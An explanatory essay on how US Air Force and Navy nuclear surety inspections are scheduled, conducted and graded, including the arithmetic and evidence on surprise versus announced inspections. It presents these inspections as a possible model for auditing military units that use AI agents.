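# Nuclear surety inspections as a model for auditing military units that deploy AI agents

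## What is a nuclear surety inspection?

A nuclear surety inspection (NSI) is the United States Air Force's recurring inspection of units that handle nuclear weapons. Inspectors watch crews do tasks such as loading a training bomb onto an aircraft or defending a storage site against people playing attackers. They also check the unit's records, equipment and buildings against the written rules. The Department of the Air Force (2023) calls the NSI a "performance and compliance inspection" in the July 2025 version of its instruction on inspections.

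The Navy inspects its own nuclear units, and both it and the Air Force follow a department-wide requirement, the nuclear weapons technical inspection (NWTI), set by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. An NSI of a nuclear-capable Air Force unit satisfies that requirement. A unit that fails can lose its certification to handle nuclear weapons.

### Surety and its four standards

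"Surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. Safety means protection against hazards such as fire or a crash. Security means protection against theft, sabotage and intruders. Control means preventing unauthorized use and keeping or regaining possession of the weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (DoD Instruction 3150.02, 2024) also includes in its definition a requirement that nothing degrade the weapon's effectiveness. Air Force inspectors can therefore fault a missile crew either for committing a weapon without a valid order or for failing to commit one when the order comes.

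These aims sometimes conflict. A lock that delays a thief also delays the crew that has to get a bomb away from a burning truck. The department therefore forbids making decisions about any one of safety, security or control without considering the other two.

Four standards sit underneath everything else in the program. In plain words, the military must prevent:

1. a nuclear explosion from a weapon caught up in an accident or a hostile act, or from one that a crew has deliberately dropped, unarmed, in an emergency;
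2. anyone deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon, or taking the steps that prepare it for arming, except under war orders or at the direction of a competent authority;
3. the same things happening by mistake, in normal conditions and in any credible abnormal ones;
4. anyone getting at a weapon or acting on it without authority, by physical or digital means, in a way that could lead to its loss or to unauthorized arming, launch or release.

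The mention of digital means is new. The 2021 version of the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) still had the older fourth standard, which required the services only to ensure "adequate security". Senior acquisition official Deborah Rosenblum said in the department's press release, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The department attributed the revision to its growing reliance on digital technology. "Digital means" covers any logical access to a weapon system's computing and control equipment through hardware, firmware or software.

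It is less clear how far the new wording has reached the units. A change to the standards takes effect only after the department and the services revise the rules that implement it. The July 2025 version of the Air Force's inspection instruction still cites as its basis the 2013 directive that the 2024 instruction cancelled, though this may just be an outdated reference. Air Force inspectors do already check whether a unit uses only nuclear-certified software in its nuclear work.

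The Department of Defense also uses "prevent" in a weaker sense than usual, to mean minimizing the possibility of an undesired event without implying absolute assurance. For the weapons themselves, the department can set numerical limits on that possibility. Under the 2014 manual, the chance that faulty components set off a warhead before launch must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or 1 in 10⁶ for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions.

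Such a figure would be hard to calculate for a loading crew on a night shift. For people, the department relies on layers of rules, training and checks to keep one failure from becoming a disaster. The best known rule requires at least two authorized people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, each able to notice an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other. An inspection tests whether these layers exist in the unit's practice as well as on paper.

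### Certification, safety studies and inspections

Certification, the safety study and the unit inspection are easy to confuse, partly because each feeds into the others.

Certification is a military department's finding, made before nuclear work starts, that procedures, people, equipment, software, facilities or an organization can do that work safely. People earn it through training, a test of their technical skill, and a reliability program that keeps checking whether they can be trusted near the weapons. An organization earns it partly by passing an NWTI. If a modification to procedures, equipment, software or facilities could degrade surety, the Department of Defense requires a new certification before anyone uses the modified item with an operational weapon system.

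A safety study covers a weapon system, such as a bomber together with its bombs, support equipment and procedures. A military department convenes a temporary group of experienced officers and civilians, none of whom may be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing that system. They read the technical analyses and accident history, watch operations at a representative sample of sites, and decide whether the system can meet the four standards. They can also draft the safety rules crews must follow. If the system falls short, the group can draft rules that let operations continue with a known vulnerability, or its chair can recommend stopping operations. A system in service has its first such review in its second year, and another at least every five years after that.

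A safety study may conclude that a bomber and its procedures are sound after looking at only some of the places where people use them. A particular wing can still have crews who skip steps, or a supervisor who has let training lapse. The recurring inspection is meant to catch such problems in individual units. Under the 2014 manual, every unit that stores, assembles, maintains or transports nuclear weapons must be inspected at least every 24 months, unless an assistant secretary of defense grants a waiver. The Department of Defense's *DoD NWTI System* (1996) had set a shorter limit of 18 months.

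Inspectors look at management, technical work, tools, storage buildings, the condition of the weapons, security, safety, supply, the personnel reliability program, and transport. Crews generally do the technical work on training weapons. They may work on a real weapon for the inspection only if it was already due for maintenance or testing at about that time.

Suppose a bomber wing is about to receive a new type of cruise missile. The Air Force certifies the loading equipment, the software and the crews. A study group examines the missile and aircraft as a system, and its safety rules must be in force before the service may take custody of the missile. Inspectors then visit the wing to check whether it is ready, and return repeatedly to check whether it still works as it should.

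### The initial inspection and the NSI

The initial nuclear surety inspection takes place before the weapons arrive. An inspector general (IG), who heads the office that inspects units on a commander's behalf, conducts it as the final step of operational certification. It applies to units new to nuclear work and to certified units about to receive a new or modified weapon or delivery system. Specialists responsible for the system and program write criteria for each inspection, and the IG must have the criteria at least 60 days in advance. For a large new mission, the IG can spread the work over a series of inspections.

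A nuclear surety inspection has only two possible results, "ready" and "not ready", and a unit or system needs a "ready" for operational certification. After a "not ready", the inspectors may reinspect on the spot if the unit can correct the fault at once. Otherwise the unit has a second inspection later, which the team chief may limit to the areas that failed.

A "ready" finding is good evidence that people who have just prepared for a known set of criteria can do the work, but much weaker evidence of how they will do it once it is routine. The criteria for the initial inspection also determine whether an NSI must follow and by when. The Department of the Air Force's wording specifies a period of 180 days. The NSI covers the full range of the unit's nuclear duties, ends in a rating instead of a "ready", and is repeated for as long as the unit keeps its nuclear mission.

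### The bodies involved

The wing is the Air Force unit under inspection, and its commander must also run a self-assessment program that covers its nuclear work. The wing reports to a major command, a headquarters responsible for several wings. The major command's IG conducts the NSI and reports directly to the head of that command. The Air Force Inspection Agency, which serves the whole department, supplies the deputy team chief and certified inspectors for the IG's team, and also inspects the work of inspection teams. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency, trains NWTI inspectors and oversees inspections for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Chairman writes the policy for NWTIs and, with the Joint Staff's help, monitors how the services carry it out. If a unit is rated unsatisfactory, its military department must notify the assistant secretary of defense who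 handles nuclear matters within 24 hours of the inspectors' closing briefing.

The Navy divides the work differently. Under rules that have since been replaced (Department of the Navy, 2010), a unit first had an acceptance inspection, then a proficiency inspection every 15 months, give or take three. The fleet commands decided whether to certify it. A unit that exceeded its certification interval without permission lost its certification, even if nobody had found anything wrong. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency separately inspected certified Navy units.

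### What the public can read

The 2014 manual, the Air Force's inspection instruction and the 2024 instruction with the four standards are public. The Navy's 2010 rules are also public but out of date. A Department of the Navy (2015) edition followed them, and a commercial catalog of standards lists even that edition as inactive. The manual on nuclear weapon security, which inspectors use to judge guards and barriers, is classified.

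The most important gap is the Chairman's own instruction, CJCSI 3263.05, which governs NWTIs and their ratings. The Federation of American Scientists' *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections* describes edition C, from March 2017, as unclassified but limited in distribution and closed to the public. The 2021 version of the 2014 manual refers to a later edition, D, from February 2019, and a Department of the Air Force publication on nuclear surety assistance visits refers to edition F. Outsiders know the instruction's contents mainly through service rules that cite it. The instruction takes precedence wherever it conflicts with the Air Force's, so a reader of the public rules cannot be sure that it doesn't override them on any given point of grading.

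Until 2017 the Air Force could describe inspection results in unclassified reports. Since then it has classified the grades, including passes, and barred any mention of them in decorations and unit awards. The Air Force said this was to avoid revealing vulnerabilities to an enemy. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists objected that decades of publication had done no reported harm to national security, and that the new secrecy would conveniently hide embarrassing failures. Because of the change, there is more public evidence on how units performed before 2017 than since.

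### AI agents and the limits of initial approval

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, accounts or equipment. For example, an agent in a military base's supply office might read requests for spare parts, search the stock records, draft the orders and, within some limit, place them. Before the office may use the agent, someone in authority approves a specific version of the model, its access to specific systems, and its supervision by staff who have had the required training.

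A year later, much of that may no longer be true. The supplier has replaced the model with a newer one. Somebody has given the agent a second account because orders were taking too long. Most of the trained staff have moved to other posts, and the sergeant who used to read each order before approving it now approves them in batches. Even if the original approval was sound, a commander can learn almost nothing about these changes from it. The commander would learn little more by testing the model again, since the model is only one of the things that changed.

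The nuclear rule on modifications would deal with part of the problem. If a new model or account counted as a significant modification, the office would need fresh approval before using it. But someone would have to recognize the change as significant and report it. If a sergeant stopped reading the orders, nobody would report it as a modification, and an inspector would probably have to visit the office and watch the work to find out.

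## How does an inspection run, and how is it graded?

The visit takes about a week. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a six-day nuclear inspection at an airlift wing, and its article *No Meltdown* describes a ten-day one at a bomber wing. Preparation starts at least a month before the visit, and a wing that does badly may still be dealing with the inspection three months after it.

The Department of the Air Force rewrote its chapter on nuclear inspections in July 2025, and that version now governs every NSI. Major commands can add their own rules. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, added many in a supplement that the department published with the older text in September 2023, and some of them may have changed since.

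### Before the inspectors arrive

The major command's inspector general (IG) enters the inspection in the Air Force's inspection database and loads the criteria into a classified version of it. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, the assistant secretary of defense who handles nuclear matters can add safety topics of special interest. At least 30 days before the inspection, the IG sends a draft schedule to the teams that will oversee the inspectors. The IG sends the final schedule, which lists every area and exercise, before the inspection starts.

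Meanwhile the wing lists what it wants to simulate or do differently from normal, and the IG must review and approve these requests at least 15 days before the inspection. This deadline means a wing normally knows about its inspection at least two weeks ahead. Each approval takes something out of the test. If a crew loading a training bomb only simulates the checks on who enters the area, for example, inspectors can't learn from that task whether the wing's guards would let a stranger in. In Europe, the IG can still make a unit demonstrate a simulated item or talk through it at a table.

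Since 2023, the Air Force has let inspectors check some of the paperwork from their own headquarters. They can do this only for items on a fixed list and for no more than ten working days in total, and they may have to follow up on site.

Headquarters specialists also make nuclear surety assistance visits to wings, where they assess all the areas that an inspection covers, according to the Department of the Air Force. Such a visit would make a convenient rehearsal, so in its general rules on assistance visits the Air Force tells units not to use them to prepare for an inspection and advises against scheduling one within 180 days of an inspection.

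A wing would naturally prefer to show inspectors its best crew, so the IG can ask for duty rosters, team lists and a list of the weapons the unit must be able to handle, and then choose the teams. The IG considers training records, shifts and each person's current standing in the reliability program, and keeps existing teams together as far as possible. Wings under Global Strike Command give the IG a pool of crews from which it can draw at random. A wing can presumably still influence who is in that pool, because it writes the duty roster. Inspectors also choose which stored weapons to look at.

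### What inspectors look at

An Air Force NSI has up to twelve graded areas, depending on the unit's mission. Ten come from the Chairman's instruction, and the Air Force adds control orders and use control.

| Graded area | Examples of what inspectors check |
|---|---|
| Management and administration | Leadership, exemptions from the rules, daily accounting for weapons |
| Technical operations | Loading and maintaining weapons, making a damaged weapon safe |
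| Tools, test, tie-down and handling equipment | Nuclear certification of vehicles and software, calibration dates |
| Condition of the stockpile | Grounding, spacing and immobilization of stored weapons |
| Storage and maintenance facilities | Hoists, roads, emergency generators |
| Security | Defense against a simulated attack, compliance with the security manual |
| Safety | Limits on explosives, fire service, radiation exposure |
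| Supply support | Shortages of parts and tools for work on the weapons |
| Personnel reliability | How the unit certifies, monitors and removes people |
| Logistics movement | Convoys, loading for transport, transfers of custody |
| Nuclear control order procedures | Crews' responses to orders to launch or to stop |
| Use control | Codes, locks and equipment for disabling a weapon |

Inspectors see most of the hands-on work during the technical operations. Before a task begins, the IG and headquarters specialists set its start and end points, and inspectors approve the state of the equipment at both. A loading crew must then carry out a complete upload and the procedures that follow it. Inspectors watch this for each type of weapon the unit uses and for each position on the aircraft, inside and outside. For comparable maintenance tasks, they watch work on only one type of weapon. Bomb disposal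 teams use training weapons to show that they can make a damaged weapon safe and prevent a nuclear explosion.

Supervisors have to stay out of the task while inspectors watch. Inspectors evaluate only the people the technical manual requires for the task, because they want to see how the work goes on an ordinary day. An inspector may end the task if a supervisor's prompting or help casts doubt on the crew's own skill or knowledge. This rule removes one source of false results, although the crew still knows that inspectors are watching.

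Inspectors also test the wing's quality assurance staff, who normally monitor maintenance, and may ask them to evaluate a task while the inspectors watch. This gives the IG some evidence of how well those staff monitor maintenance during the long periods between inspections.

Some equipment checks are also practical. Inspectors want to see the automatic switch connect an emergency generator when the power fails, and the generator carry the building's actual load. They also open a sample of storage bags to see whether the required parts are inside.

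### The attack exercise

For security, inspectors rely mainly on performance. They still sample the unit's compliance with the classified security manual, where possible during the exercises themselves.

The IG's team writes a scenario with advice from headquarters specialists. The scenario must portray the kind of attackers described in a Defense Intelligence Agency threat assessment and in a local version of that assessment. The opposing force, which plays the attackers, and the exercise controllers know the attack's goal, such as theft, destruction or sabotage. If the opposing force reaches a simulated weapon, the inspectors may immediately start a second exercise in which the guards must recapture or recover it.

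Under the Global Strike supplement, inspectors should also look, where the scenario allows, at how guards report and track the attackers, how the command center performs, how fast the response force deploys, and whether guards use force properly.

The exercise takes place near real weapons and armed guards, so inspectors have to make it obvious that it is an exercise. They mark participants with vests or belts, give safety briefings, announce the exercise over the normal command channels and keep it apart from real operations. Global Strike Command's inspectors pause the exercise if guards have to respond to something real. These precautions are necessary, but because of them the exercise can't test whether a guard would recognize an unannounced attack.

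Global Strike Command allows members of the inspected unit to play the opposing force, provided that they become "trusted agents", people whom the IG tells about the plan and who must keep it secret. They know the unit's weak points better than most outsiders would, but they also have a stake in its grade. The IG directs their actions, which should limit how easy they can go on their colleagues.

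Losing the fight may not by itself cause a unit to fail. To decide whether the unit met the nuclear weapons security standard, inspectors weigh the outcome together with the unit's compliance with technical requirements and the contribution of supporting forces and alarm systems. Because the manual containing that standard is classified, the public can't tell how much a unit may get wrong and still pass.

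### Reliability, control orders and codes

Inspectors test the personnel reliability program with scenarios, interviews and observation of daily work. They might ask who tells the commander when a member of a loading team starts taking a medicine that causes drowsiness, who takes that person off the team, and who decides on their return.

In 2023 inspectors reviewed records only as part of such a scenario or to follow up a possible finding. The 2025 version allows them to sample medical and personnel records more freely, as long as records are not their only focus. The change seems sensible because a scenario tests whether staff know the procedure, but inspectors need records to check whether staff followed it in real cases.

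Nuclear control orders tell crews to prepare, launch or stop. Missile crews respond to them in a simulator that reproduces their launch center. Bomber crews go through orders covering posture, launch, execution and termination, and inspectors grade each evaluation pass or fail. For crews of nuclear-capable fighters, the team chief may accept a performance that a certified inspector saw within the previous 90 days.

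If no suitable simulator or set of decoding documents is available, inspectors give a written test based on a scenario. They may add a general knowledge test, but it can't replace the scenario test. The pass mark for both is 90 percent.

The people who write these tests are not always independent of those who take them. In Global Strike Command, the headquarters operations staff write the scripts for missile crews and command posts, and US Strategic Command, which would direct nuclear forces in war, reviews them. The same staff maintain a bank of tests for bomber crews. If they lack the expertise to write these tests, the bomber wings send specialists each year to write a new set, and the headquarters picks one at random. A bomber crew could therefore face questions that a colleague from its own wing helped write.

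Inspectors also go through the emergency checklists in launch centers, command posts and the folders aircrews would take on a mission. They check the configuration records for the missile silos and launch centers to verify that the unit installed the right codes. They watch code controllers carry out a complete loading of the codes, and have a team use a training device to practice disabling a weapon.

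### From observation to finding

An inspector must intervene if a crew is about to injure someone or damage equipment, for example by towing a trailer while a strap on the training bomb is still loose. With real weapons, the inspector must also intervene to prevent an unsafe or insecure situation or an unreliable weapon. Once an inspector intervenes, the unit gets no credit for nuclear surety compliance. Otherwise, the record could show a success when the crew finished the task correctly only because the inspector stepped in.

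The IG may not base a determination on a chain of further events that are credible but not inevitable. If a truck lacks its required fire extinguisher, an inspector can fault the unit for that, but can't grade it as if the truck had caught fire, the fire had spread and the crew had been unable to put it out. Without this limit, grades would depend heavily on the inspector's imagination, because one can imagine almost any small fault leading to a disaster.

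This restriction has a drawback, because serious accidents often result from several small faults occurring together. The military leaves much of the analysis of such combinations to the safety studies, but both the studies and the inspectors could miss a combination found in only one wing.

The team chief also has to consider whether a deficiency comes from an individual's error, a faulty process or procedure in part of the unit, or a problem throughout the unit. A mechanic may miss a step out of tiredness, because one workshop's checklist omits it, or because nobody ever checks and the whole squadron has stopped doing it. Retraining the mechanic would help only in the first case, if at all.

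The Air Force's general list of cause codes for inspection findings goes well beyond individual mistakes. It includes inadequate training, obsolete guidance, too few staff, excessive workload and poor supervision. One code covers deliberate violations, including those that have become common practice. Some causes lie outside the unit, such as guidance from a higher headquarters that contradicts other approved guidance.

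If inspectors find a problem unrelated to nuclear policy, they tell the commander and add it to the wing's ordinary inspection record. It doesn't count as a surety deficiency.

### Ratings and critical deficiencies

Inspectors give each graded area a rating in words, called an adjectival rating. Global Strike Command's 2023 supplement defines five:

- Outstanding: work done strictly according to the directives and with a superior degree of professionalism.
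- Excellent: work that follows the directives or departs from them only slightly.
- Acceptable: satisfactory completion of the requirements. The commander must still address every deficiency.
- Marginal: considerable or substantial departures from the directives, which need thorough and timely attention from the commander.
- Unacceptable: major departures from the directives and a failure to meet minimum standards, which need immediate attention from a higher headquarters.

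These definitions mostly measure how closely a unit follows the written rules. A crew that handled an unexpected problem very well would get little credit unless the directives covered that problem.

The scale may have changed since. In September 2024 the Department of the Air Force (2024) told inspectors to use some ratings in addition to those in the Chairman's instruction. The July 2025 version dropped the additional ratings and refers only to the Chairman's instruction, which the public can't read. The 2025 version still uses "acceptable" and "unacceptable" for graded areas.

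The overall rating is much less detailed than the ratings for individual areas. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the "satisfactory" given to the missile wing at Minot, North Dakota, as the highest rating available, so a wing can be outstanding in several areas without this showing in its overall result. The failing grade is "unsatisfactory".

A critical deficiency is the most serious class of finding. A single critical deficiency in nuclear control orders makes that area unacceptable if it creates a credible possibility of compromising the safety or reliability of nuclear weapons. Use control is unacceptable if the unit mishandles codes or coding equipment in a way that leads, or could lead, to losing track of them, or if someone installs the wrong codes in a weapon.

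The Air Force gives examples of conditions that may count as critical deficiencies in these two areas:

- a crew releases a weapon after an order to stop, at the wrong time or at the wrong target;
- a crew fails to release a weapon when directed;
- controllers fail to pass on an order correctly;
- a team fails to follow the procedure for disabling a weapon.

The list is not complete, and an item on it may not apply in every situation, so the team chief still has to use judgment.

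The exact rule for when a failed area fails the whole inspection also appears to be in the Chairman's instruction, but the public material suggests that good areas don't compensate for a bad one. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that wings needed "essentially a perfect score" to pass, and in *No Meltdown* it gave improper tire pressure on a transport vehicle as an example of how small a relevant fault could be. The re-inspection rules fit this reading, because an unsatisfactory unit has to correct its deficient areas and can't make up for them elsewhere.

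Under this standard, a wing can be good at most of its work and still fail fairly often, because it must avoid failure in every area. If a wing has a 95 percent chance of avoiding failure in each of twelve areas, and the areas are independent, its chance of passing the whole inspection is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. If the chance in each area rises to 99 percent, the overall figure is about 89 percent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the true probabilities and real areas are not independent. Poor leadership, for example, would affect many of them at once.

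Failing a wing for one serious fault is probably right for a military that aims to prevent even one accident, because excellent calibration records won't stop an attacker who gets past the guards. The disadvantage is that the overall rating alone doesn't distinguish a wing with one serious fault from a wing in general disorder, since both are rated "unsatisfactory".

### The report and the re-inspection

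The team chief gives the unit its result at a closing briefing. If the result is unsatisfactory, the assistant secretary of defense must be notified within 24 hours of the briefing, so the Pentagon learns of the failure well before the written report is due. The Air Force's 2024 memorandum gave inspectors 30 days to finish a formal report, or 60 for reserve units. They file reports on nuclear inspections only in the classified database.

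If a unit fails because of a fault that is easy to fix, the team chief may re-inspect it before the team leaves the base. Since 2025, this has required the agreement of both the unit's commander and the service's certification authority. Involving the certification authority makes sense because the unit's certification depends partly on the result. Even if the unit then does everything correctly, the re-inspected area can be rated no higher than "unacceptable (re-inspected to acceptable)", and the overall rating becomes "unsatisfactory (re-inspected to satisfactory)".

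Otherwise the IG schedules a re-inspection with the unit's commander once headquarters specialists judge the unit ready. The re-inspection must take place within 90 days of the end of the original inspection. The team chief may then give the areas new ratings, after considering whether the team examined them as thoroughly as in a full NSI. A unit that succeeds receives a plain "satisfactory". Under the 2023 version, the team chief could choose between that rating and the longer wording.

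### A wing that fails one exercise

In a hypothetical inspection, all twelve graded areas apply to a bomber wing, and inspectors rate eleven of them acceptable or better. On the fourth night, an opposing force attacks a storage building to steal a training bomb. The guards report the attack at once, but a controller in the security command center sends the response force to the wrong side of the building. The attackers reach the bomb. The inspectors start a recapture exercise, and the guards recover the bomb 40 minutes later.

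The inspectors also notice that one guard's spare radio battery was flat. This would have mattered only if the first battery had failed, which it didn't, so they can note a breach of the wing's rules but can't treat the guard as having lost contact. The attackers did gain access to the bomb in the exercise, so the inspectors can count that against the wing. After weighing the delay, the recapture and the performance of the alarms, they decide that the wing didn't meet the security standard and record a critical deficiency.

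The team chief then looks for the cause and finds that the controller followed the wing's instructions correctly, but the card for that building still showed an entrance that builders had closed a year before. The cards for the other buildings are right, and controllers on other shifts know how to use them. The team chief concludes that the problem is a faulty procedure in one part of the unit. Security is still rated unacceptable, and the wing is rated unsatisfactory overall.

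The security squadron corrects the card the next morning and briefs every shift. The certification authority and the wing commander agree to an on-the-spot re-inspection. That night a different shift faces a new attack on another building. The controller has to use the revised set of cards, and the guards stop the attackers outside. Security is now rated "unacceptable (re-inspected to acceptable)", and the wing's final rating is "unsatisfactory (re-inspected to satisfactory)". Because that rating still includes "unsatisfactory", the Air Force presumably has to notify the Pentagon within 24 hours, even though the wing has already fixed the fault.

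Now suppose the team chief had found that most of the controllers had never practiced directing a response force, and that their supervisors had signed the training records anyway. Nobody could correct that overnight. The wing would have to retrain its controllers, satisfy the headquarters specialists that it was ready, and pass a scheduled re-inspection within 90 days. If it did, its final rating would be "satisfactory". Anyone who compared only the final ratings would think better of this wing than of the one with the outdated card, even though this wing had the worse problem.

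## Do inspections without warning find more?

Surprise should help inspectors because a warned unit can prepare. At the second wing in the last example, controllers had never practiced directing a response force, but supervisors signed their training records anyway. With a few weeks' notice, the supervisors could have drilled the controllers until the inspection and stopped afterward. Inspectors who arrived unannounced would have seen how the controllers normally performed. Surprise matters less for problems that a unit can't fix in the time available, such as a shortage of experienced mechanics.

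No one has published a comparison of nuclear units inspected with and without warning, and outsiders can't easily make one now that the Air Force keeps the grades secret. The best controlled evidence comes from Danish hospitals, where inspecting without warning made no measurable difference.

### How the services have used surprise

The Department of Defense's 1996 manual allowed the services to hold "limited notice inspections, as necessary", but its inspection policy didn't say how short the notice had to be. In 2010, the Department of the Navy allowed up to three working days' warning for "no-notice" inspections, which were meant to measure day-to-day readiness. In three days a unit can tidy a workshop, rehearse a procedure and move its weakest people to another shift, though it probably can't retrain them. The Department of the Navy's 2015 edition covered both "no-notice" and "minimal-notice"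 inspections, so by then the Navy presumably distinguished between the two.

Surprise is harder for the Air Force than for the Navy. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reported in *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) that the Navy typically sent 12 to 15 inspectors to a submarine crew for three or four days. The Air Force typically sent 65 to 80 to a wing for six to eight days, once every 18 months.

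The Air Force turned to no-notice inspections after August 2007, when one of its bomber units moved nuclear weapons without authorization from Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale, Louisiana. In May 2009, the 5th Bomb Wing at Minot had its first no-notice nuclear surety inspection (NSI). Inspectors spent ten days on 14 graded areas and rated the wing satisfactory. In *5BW completes NSI with satisfactory rating*, Arellano (2009), the base's head of public affairs, wrote that no-notice inspections keep units at the highest standards every day. The wing's commander, Colonel Joel Westa, said he was "a fan" of them and that his wing had passed "with no preparation".

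That last claim is true only in a narrow sense. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the wing had been re-tested the previous summer, and that officials said grading had become tougher since the 2007 incident. The wing may not have known the date, but it had good reason to expect a hard inspection and most of a year to prepare. Another wing at Minot did have warning. Arellano said the base's missile wing, which belonged to a different command, was already preparing for its own inspection in June.

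In December 2009 the new Air Force Global Strike Command took over all three missile wings. A week later it began limited no-notice inspections of the wings, and all three passed. In a press release that Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted, the command's head, Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, said the inspections were a way to gauge the wings' readiness and the command's own ability to inspect. An inspection team that is still learning its job could miss problems even if it arrives without warning.

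Four passes in four surprise inspections don't show whether inspectors found more or less than they would have on a scheduled visit. The wings might have been in good shape, or the inspections might not have been very thorough. A pass was already the usual result. According to the Defense Science Board, inspectors had passed 20 of the 21 units they inspected between September 2007 and April 2008. A count of the deficiencies found with and without warning would be much more useful than the ratings, but neither the Air Force nor the Navy has published one.

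By late 2010, inspections had become quite predictable again. The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) found that headquarters staff visited each unit six months before its scheduled NSI. The visits were meant as assistance but had become ungraded inspections, which let units rehearse and reminded them of the NSI date. Several commanders told the board that headquarters used the visits to avoid the embarrassment of a failed NSI.

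The board recommended returning to a single NSI every 18 months because constant inspection had become an excessive burden on the wings and created distrust. But a wing on a regular schedule also knows roughly when to get ready.

### How much notice do units get now?

The Air Force's written policy still favors surprise inspections. In September 2023 rules, the Department of the Air Force called no-notice and minimum-notice inspections "an essential component" of its inspection system and let the inspecting commander decide how much warning to give. Air National Guard wings, which rely heavily on part-time members, get at least 48 hours' notice, except for units on alert.

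For an NSI, other parts of the same rules make a real surprise unlikely. The IG has to schedule the inspection through "gatekeepers", officials who coordinate all outside visits to a unit. The gatekeeper at each major command keeps a projected schedule for the next 60 months. The schedulers at headquarters are "trusted agents", who must protect any surprise, and the wing's own gatekeeper isn't listed as one. In Global Strike Command, however, the IG coordinates all inspections by notifying the wing's leaders. The command also wants the wing commander to endorse unusual requests for simulations and wants those requests at least 90 days before a scheduled inspection, so a commander who endorses one must know about the inspection roughly three months ahead.

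Officials have argued for surprise inspections more openly than against them, but the scheduling rules suggest why they often give warning. Gatekeepers are supposed to protect training days, prevent two teams from arriving at the same time, and keep inspections from overlapping with deployments. An NSI also draws on inspectors from several organizations, who need to plan their travel. An attack exercise close to real weapons and armed guards also needs careful preparation to prevent anyone from being shot.

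Global Strike Command also makes no-notice on-site visits, which are separate from NSIs. A team of about 15 can visit any of the command's units at any time, mainly to watch daily operations. The team looks at areas that headquarters considers risky, briefs the unit's commander before leaving, and records deficiencies in the unit's continuing evaluation. These visits are part of the Air Force's general inspection program and don't produce an NSI rating, so a wing can't lose its "satisfactory" rating directly because of one. The rules allow the IG to make these visits but set no minimum number.

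A scheduled NSI can still contain surprises. Inspectors are supposed to choose crews at random, they pick which stored weapons to examine, and they keep the attack scenario from the guards. The wing knows the week and the subjects of the inspection, but not who will have to load a bomb or where the attackers will come from. To be safe, it has to prepare everyone, which is harder than preparing one good crew, though everyone only has to stay ready for a week or so.

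### The arithmetic of surprise

Suppose a tired night crew skips the second person's check of a tie-down strap on 30 percent of ordinary days, but never when it expects an inspection. An announced inspection would never catch this, however long it lasted, but a surprise visit on a random day would have a 30 percent chance of catching it. If a unit breaks a rule on a share *p* of days and inspectors make *n* independent surprise visits, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

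The last column below assumes that the unit hears about each visit in advance half the time.

| Number of visits | Announced | True surprise | Surprise that leaks half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 0% | 51% | 28% |
| 3 | 0% | 66% | 39% |
| 7 | 0% | 92% | 68% |

So a single surprise visit would miss this unit more often than not. A better than 90 percent chance of catching it takes seven visits, and at one every 18 months, the seventh would come nine years after the first. Surprise inspections are worth much more if they are frequent, which is a reason to make them small and cheap.

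The calculation assumes that inspectors always notice the fault if it happens on the day they visit, that they choose the day without regard to the unit's habits, and that one visit's result doesn't affect the chance of the next. These assumptions often fail. If only the night crew skips the check and inspectors always come in the morning, the true chance of catching it may be close to zero. If the unit breaks the rule only in months when it is short of staff, three visits in the same month are barely more likely to catch it than one.

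An inspection team's arrival is also hard to hide. Seventy inspectors need rooms, vehicles and permission to enter restricted areas. Even Global Strike Command's team of 15 needs the unit's help on arrival to get onto the access list. Someone at the gate can phone the workshop before the inspectors get there. Everyone knows after the first day, so a ten-day no-notice inspection provides only about one day of surprise. Documents the unit completed before the team arrived are useful because nobody filled them in with that visit in mind.

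A predictable cycle can make surprise inspections ineffective even if nobody leaks the date. Under the Navy's 2010 rules, regular inspections came 12 to 18 months apart, with a target of 15. A unit that had just passed could expect no regular inspection for a year. Suppose it relaxed for those 12 months and then followed the rules until inspectors arrived at some random point in the next six. On average it would be lax for 12 months out of every 15, or 80 percent of the time, and no regular inspection would catch it, with or without notice. To close this gap, inspectors would sometimes have to return soon after a unit passed, though a maximum interval between inspections is still sensible.

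Finally, a surprise inspection finds more than an announced one only when a unit would otherwise hide something. Before the 2007 incident, bomber units had stopped formally recording the change of custody when weapons moved around the base. The Defense Science Board found no mention of this in past NSI reports, although inspectors regularly examined weapons movements. If crews thought the shortcut was normal, they would have had no reason to stop it for an announced inspection. In that case, inspectors needed to recognize the fault when they saw it, and an earlier or less expected visit wouldn't have helped.

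### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals resemble nuclear units in some useful ways. They do dangerous work around the clock under extensive written rules, and outside teams inspect them to decide whether they keep their accreditation.

Lars Ehlers and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, ran a randomized trial in Denmark. They invited every public hospital in the country, and 23 (77 percent) took part. They randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Nine trained inspectors, grouped into teams at random, did all the visits and checked 113 indicators of organization, patient care and safety.

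Across 16,202 measurements, non-compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower in the hospitals that had no warning. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant difference on the six most safety-critical standards.

This is fairly strong evidence that warned organizations don't hide a great deal across the board, but weaker evidence that they don't hide a few important things. If surprise inspections had found 30 points more non-compliance on three of the 113 indicators, and every indicator had equal weight, the average would have risen by only 0.8 points, which is within the trial's margin of error. A nuclear wing can fail an inspection because of one critical deficiency, so a few hidden faults matter more there than the average does. The hospitals had also volunteered,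 and all knew they were in a study of inspections.

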